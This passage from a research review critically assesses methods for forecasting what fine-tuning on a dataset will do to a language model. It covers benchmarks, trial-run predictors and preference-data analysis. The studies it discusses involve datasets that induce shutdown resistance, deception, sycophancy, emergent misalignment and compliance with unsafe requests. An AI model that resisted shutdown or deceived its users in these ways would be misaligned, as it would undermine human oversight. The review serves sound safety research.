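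MDF took about 8 minutes for each of the two Qwen3-14B forecasts, which was 21 and 35 minutes less than fine-tuning. For Gemma 3, a 12-billion-weight model, the pandas forecast took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for fine-tuning. These savings don't justify errors of 70 or 80 points when a developer can fine-tune the model instead.

### Human and model readers

This kind of forecast needs only the dataset, so it also works for commercial models whose internal activity is hidden. Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read small datasets and predict which of eight behaviours training on each one would induce. The behaviours included resisting shutdown and writing as if in the nineteenth century. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 guesses about 64 datasets, and 63% of those guesses named a behaviour that the dataset did induce. OpenAI's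 GPT-5.6 Sol named one 86% of the time.

Under the original scoring, which accepted only the behaviour each dataset was meant to induce, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, while random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Ye and colleagues discovered only after the study that many of the datasets induced several of the behaviours, so they changed the scoring to count any induced behaviour as correct. Under the new scoring, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

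Chance is also too low a baseline for the new scoring. About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always predicting that effect would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol usually predicted it when it missed the intended behaviour, so its 57% under the original scoring is better evidence than its new score that it can predict effects from the data.

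All of these figures depend on the choice of datasets. Ye and colleagues chose the 64 datasets from a collection of data with surprising side effects. They picked them to cover a range of surprise, measured by how many of three language models failed to predict the effect. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on the least surprising datasets and 5 points above it on the most surprising. Their 63% is an average over this mixture, so it is weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary data. If readers were right about 90% of ordinary datasets and 55% of surprising ones, they would score 72.5% on an equal mixture, but almost 90% on a mixture with one surprising dataset in a hundred.

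The selection affects the language model's score more directly, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three models whose failures determined which datasets counted as surprising. Including more of the datasets it had failed on would probably have lowered its score of 86%. In one respect, though, the study was easier than real screening, because every dataset induced at least one listed behaviour, so the readers never had to decide whether a dataset was harmless.

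Surprising effects also depended more on the base model, so a reader who sees only the data lacks some of the relevant information. Of the datasets whose effects the three language models had predicted correctly, 84% had the same effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned, compared with 53% of the datasets that all three had got wrong.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would clearly increase a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy. The questions cover 17 models, 16 failures and 32 datasets, including some with no harmful effect. In the test set, which used new datasets and the five strongest models, the failure increased in about 22% of cases. When Chen and colleagues simply asked 17 leading language models for a probability,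 the models' AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing.

A forecaster that combined four numbers did much better, with an AUC of 0.80:

- how often this failure had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how coherently the dataset pushes towards this failure, as rated by a language model after another had searched the dataset and written a report
- the highest such rating for any of the failures, as a sign of a broad push towards misbehaviour
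- how often the base model already shows this failure.

A logistic regression fitted to the results of earlier runs turned these numbers into a probability. It relied most on the sign of a broad push, which is consistent with the persona explanation of emergent misalignment.

This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. If it is equally accurate for both outcomes, then among 100 ordinary cases it would correctly predict 15 of the 22 increases and wrongly predict an increase in 24 other cases. The average squared error of its probabilities was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when given the same four numbers, but its average squared error was 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

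Chen and colleagues measured the failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in conversation. Using the forecasts to filter ordinary chat data generally led to fewer misaligned choices on these questions. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

Reading a dataset takes little compute, but the regression needs results from past fine-tuning runs. Its accuracy levelled off at about 1,000 cases, which requires at least 63 runs, each tested for 16 failures. A developer with one small dataset would do better to fine-tune on it once and measure the failures directly. A company that screens thousands of customers' datasets could use the forecast to decide which to test first.

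### Test scores from statistics and a short trial run

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a model's score after fine-tuning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and how poorly a language model predicts its text. The other ten come from a trial run of 100 steps, such as how steadily the loss falls and how large the gradients are. Many small decision trees, trained together on past fine-tuning runs, predict the final score from these numbers.

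They carried out more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B with different datasets and settings, and held back 370 to test the forecasts. The typical (root-mean-square) errors, in percentage points, were:

| Basis of the forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the loss from the trial run | 7.43 |
| Dataset statistics alone | 3.50 |
| Trial-run measurements alone | 3.38 |
| Scores of smaller models | 2.11 |
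| TuneAhead (statistics and trial run) | 1.47 |

TuneAhead's forecast was within 3 points of the true score in 95% of the runs. Final scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points (calculated from the reported results), so much of the task was to separate very bad runs from good ones. Choosing between two good datasets whose scores differ by one point would be much harder. The forecasts don't carry over from one base model to another, so Llama 3 8B needed a new set of past runs. With only 400 runs in total on that model, the typical error was 5.02 points.

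Screening runs with TuneAhead saves compute but loses some good runs. If a developer wants runs that score above 55%, TuneAhead would select 36% of the candidates, keep 94.5% of the good ones and save 58% of the compute. It is weaker at finding the very best runs. Only 2.9% of the runs scored above 70%, but TuneAhead selected 8.8%, and nearly three-quarters of those it selected did not score above 70%.

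These savings don't count the compute used for the past runs. In an illustration, Luo and colleagues use a figure of about 3 GPU hours per run. At that rate, the roughly 930 runs available to build the forecaster would take about 2,800 GPU hours. A developer who saves 1.75 GPU hours per candidate would have to screen about 1,600 candidates to recover that compute.

The 100-step trial run makes even less sense for a small dataset. It would be more than a quarter as long as the roughly 370 steps Paulo and colleagues needed to train a model on bad career advice. With 1,000 examples in batches of 16, a full pass takes 63 steps, so the trial would last longer than the training it was meant to replace. Exam scores also don't measure a model's conduct, and Luo and colleagues warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter.

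How long should a trial run be? Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, split the expected squared error of the best possible forecast after c trial steps into two parts:

L(c) = L_int + V(c)

L_int is the error that would remain even after watching the whole training run. V(c) is the extra error from having seen only its first c steps. They argue that once training has settled into a stable phase, V(c) can't shrink faster than Kc^(−α), where K and α are positive numbers that depend on the task and the optimiser. Each further step is therefore worth less than the one before. If V(c) follows this curve exactly and each step costs p, in the same units as the squared error, the best length is

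c* = (αK/p)^(1/(α+1))

With K = 100, α = 1 and p = 0.01, the best trial run takes 100 steps and leaves a reducible error of 1. Quadrupling K only doubles the best length, to 200 steps. TuneAhead's results show the same diminishing returns. Its typical error fell from 3.50 to 1.47 points as the trial grew from 0 to 100 steps, but barely improved over the next 100.

The split is sound, but the explanation of L_int is less so. The paper attributes L_int partly to a poor match between data and model, but a poor match would lower a score without making it unpredictable. The size of L_int also depends on what the observer records, because anyone who had watched the whole run, including the final weights, could test the model and leave only the noise in the test. The formula for c* treats a lower limit on the error as the error itself. It also requires a developer to estimate K and α from repeated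 trial runs of several lengths, which for a small dataset would take longer than fine-tuning.

### Behaviours nobody thought to measure

Each of these methods, like forecasts of memorisation, predicts a measure that someone has already chosen, such as a trait direction, a question about favourite animals or an exam score. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned a model to explain science like a rubber duck, and as a side effect it recommended whisky to classmates. A developer would have had no reason to ask for a forecast of how often it did so. Even with a list of eight behaviours, Ye and colleagues learned only after their study how many of their datasets induced more than one.

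Predicting the fine-tuned weights would cover every behaviour at once, but the practical way to get those weights is to fine-tune. People can also talk to a fine-tuned model, notice something odd and then decide what to measure. They could read MDF's replies in the same way, but an odd reply might come from the disturbance rather than the data.

Some side effects can be forecast without a list of candidate behaviours. In another test, Ye and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and name four possible side effects. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the known effect. Ye and colleagues estimated from a sample that this figure modestly overstates the failures, because some guesses named other effects that the datasets really had. However, naming four side effects for every dataset is likely to raise false alarms.

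In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) searched preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected reply, for behaviours they had not named in advance. They extracted features of the replies with a sparse autoencoder, grouped related features, and ranked the groups by how much more often they appeared in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. They then trained a Llama 3.1 8B model on the data. The ranking predicted how the model's replies changed, explaining 90% of the variation for features across the dataset and 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt. They also used the ranking to find examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model scored worse on safety.

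The dataset was far larger than those considered here, and ordinary fine-tuning data contain no rejected replies to compare. The prompts used to check the predictions also came from the same dataset, so the 90% doesn't measure how well the method forecasts behaviour on unrelated subjects, where emergent misalignment appears. Bhalla and colleagues still rely on a person to spot problems in the ranked groups, and those groups might not include a side effect that appears only on subjects absent from the data.
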